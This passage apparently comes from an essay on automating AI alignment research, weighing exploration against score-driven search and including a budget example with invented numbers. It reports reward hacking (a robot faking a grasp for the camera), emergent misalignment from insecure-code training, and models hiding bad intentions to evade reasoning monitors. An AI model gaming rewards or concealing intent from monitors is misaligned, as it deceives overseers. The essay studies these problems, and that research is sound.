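The stepping-stone argument is most likely to hold for empirical research, because experiments can test a result that nobody was looking for. In 2025, for example, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also became misaligned in unrelated conversations. The finding grew out of earlier work on whether models can describe their own learned habits. An agent scored on producing well-behaved models would have had good reason to discard the misaligned ones, even though they gave researchers a new way to study how misalignment arises.

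Flawed results are most likely to survive in conceptual work. People still disagree about philosophical and political questions after centuries of argument, so a reviewer's agreement is weak evidence that an agent is right. Carlsmith suggests ways to improve this, such as putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI help lets those people catch them. Experiments like this are empirical, so agents that do empirical work well could help people check conceptual work.

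### Whether alignment has a usable score

Leo Gao asks whether alignment can advance by steady improvement on chosen metrics or first needs a change in its basic concepts. Gao proposes studying how these two kinds of progress have been related in the history of other fields. If alignment needs new concepts, today's metrics may measure the wrong things.

A LessWrong commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that alignment research is at a permanent disadvantage to capabilities research, because capabilities research has measures that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as revenue, while only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. A company can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from releasing a dangerous one.

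The contrast is fair for alignment as a whole, but some parts of alignment have scores good enough to use. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced sycophancy and deception on tests the agents had never seen. However, Chen and colleagues say a failure may have no benchmark if it is new, or if it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. So scores are most useful against failures people already understand.

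An accurate score can also be no help to a search. In a reply to Marks, the alignment researcher Fabien Roger predicts that an auditing method will often find a given model's flaw either nearly every time or almost never. Such a score can confirm that a method works but can't help an agent find one. The digital organisms rewarded only for EQU had the same problem. Marks trusts intermediate scores more than Roger does.

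Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, worries that the test models differ too much from the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so auditors can often expose those aims just by provoking the models. He does not expect this to work on the models that matter most.

### Two alignment tools with different origins

People who wanted safer AI developed learning from human feedback for that purpose. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind looked for a way to train a system on goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second program learned to give each clip a reward that would explain the choices, by this rule:

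P(a person prefers A to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

where r is the reward. If clip A has a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, the rule predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The first program then trained to earn more of this reward, and people compared more clips.

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons. They measured progress on other tasks with the scores already built into video games and simulations, and hid those scores from the program. So they had a fixed goal and a good stand-in for it. They also ran into the problem that worries Bowkis and colleagues. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

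Written-out reasoning, by contrast, came from work meant to improve models' answers rather than their safety. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve more problems if they first write out the steps. This raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from 18 to 57 per cent.

In August 2022 the alignment researcher Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing models by reading their reasoning. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught more cheating when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. They also found that this kind of monitoring is fragile, because a model trained not to express bad intentions may hide them and keep cheating.

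A search guided by an alignment score might well have rejected written-out reasoning. Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported in December 2022 that asking models to reason step by step made them more likely to give harmful or biased answers. The technique survived because other researchers were trying to improve mathematics scores instead. Like Apollo's inherited engines, this example supports having many groups with different goals more directly than it supports having no goals.

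Alignment researchers found one tool by looking for it and happened to notice the other. These two famous successes cannot show which approach works more often, because nobody has a list of the times each approach failed.

### Who would notice a useful by-product

Lanham could see a use for written-out reasoning because she already wanted a way to oversee models. An agent or reviewer sorting exploratory results has to make similar connections between results and problems thousands of times, often for problems that nobody has described yet.

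Current models have not shown that they can do this. In *TASTE*, most did no better than chance at matching researchers' choices between safety proposals. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that fuzzy tasks such as using research taste could become the bottleneck. The essay also reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives to researchers. But proposing good ideas is different from spotting the one useful result among a thousand.

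If agents store their results in a searchable form, a by-product can be useful later even if nobody sees its value at first. Someone with a particular problem can search for a solution, as Cetus did when it found the heat-resistant enzyme in the literature. But a large store will contain many false results, so anyone who uses a result from it has to test it again.

### How much time there is

Results whose importance is recognised only years later are no help if the danger comes first. In Carlsmith's most frightening scenarios, AI systems rapidly speed up capabilities work while safety still depends on slow, scarce human researchers.

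Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about a two-stage plan. The first stage is to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human researchers, which Carlsmith thinks mainly requires much more empirical work of the kind being done now. Those systems could then take on more of the conceptual work. If this is right, a company with little time should concentrate on known problems first and could explore later, when the AI systems make exploration faster. But concentrating on known problems will not produce a safe system if the first stage needs an idea that nobody is looking for.

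What agents can explore also depends on how long they can work alone. In spring 2026, David Demitri Africa projected that in a moderate case, agents would manage tasks of about a week by mid-2027. Researchers could then hand over open-ended empirical work, but not a full research cycle. In a faster case, human researchers would by then spend most or all of their time managing AI systems.

### Whether by-products make AI more capable

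Both tools helped with alignment and also made AI more capable or more useful. Written-out reasoning began as a way to get better answers. Learning from human feedback helped turn language models into assistants that people wanted to use, including ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success intensified competition between AI companies.

Carlsmith doubts that safety researchers should hold back much for this reason. Companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety work probably speeds them up only slightly, and the benefit to safety can outweigh that. This argument is more convincing for a small outside group than for agents inside a leading AI company, whose results may reach the people building the next model within hours.

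Exploration may also help capabilities more than alignment because progress on capabilities is easier to measure. If an agent finds a trick that makes training cheaper, a colleague can confirm its value the same day. There is no such test for a result that could help with oversight in two years. The company might therefore recognise most of the by-products that speed up AI and miss most of those that make it safer. It could restrict who sees the results, but then fewer people could notice a use for them in alignment.

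### A budget with invented numbers

Suppose a company can spend each run on a scored problem or on exploration. A scored run yields 1 unit of progress on alignment. An exploratory run has a 0.02 chance of finding a stepping stone worth 100 units, and someone recognises it with probability q. Otherwise the run yields nothing. The average yield of an exploratory run is

0.02 × 100 × q = 2q

so exploration pays only if q is greater than 0.5. All these numbers are invented, and modest changes to them alter the answer a good deal.

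| Change to the example | Exploration pays if |
|---|---|
| None | q is above 0.5 |
| Checking each exploratory run costs 0.4 units | q is above 0.7 |
| Half the recognised stepping stones come too late to use | Never |
| The chance of finding a stepping stone is 0.01 | Never |
| Scored runs have levelled off and yield only 0.2 units | q is above 0.1 |

The last row matters because scores can level off, as they did in Chen and colleagues' week-long runs. A company could therefore start with scored runs and move some of its budget to exploration when the score stops rising.

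The example also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a more generous reviewer raises q from 0.6 to 0.9 but also recommends a fifth of the runs that found nothing. If following up each of those uses up 5 units, the false alarms use up 0.98 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.98 units per run, more than the 0.6 units gained. A false alarm that nobody catches could do far more harm if it ends up in a safety assessment.

The average also leaves out the risk of finding nothing. With q at 0.6, a hundred exploratory runs yield 120 units on average, compared with 100 from scored runs. But the chance that all the exploratory runs yield nothing is 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 30 per cent, and it is higher if the agents are copies that explore the same places and miss the same things. Valuing each stepping stone at 100 units also assumes that someone will find the remaining steps, since a stepping stone to a goal that nobody reaches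 may be worth very little.

A company could estimate q, even though nobody can measure the value of an undiscovered stepping stone. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed research that is too recent for them to have seen in training. An experimenter could also mix old results that are known to have been useful later with results that led nowhere, then count how many of each kind the agents and human reviewers pick as useful.
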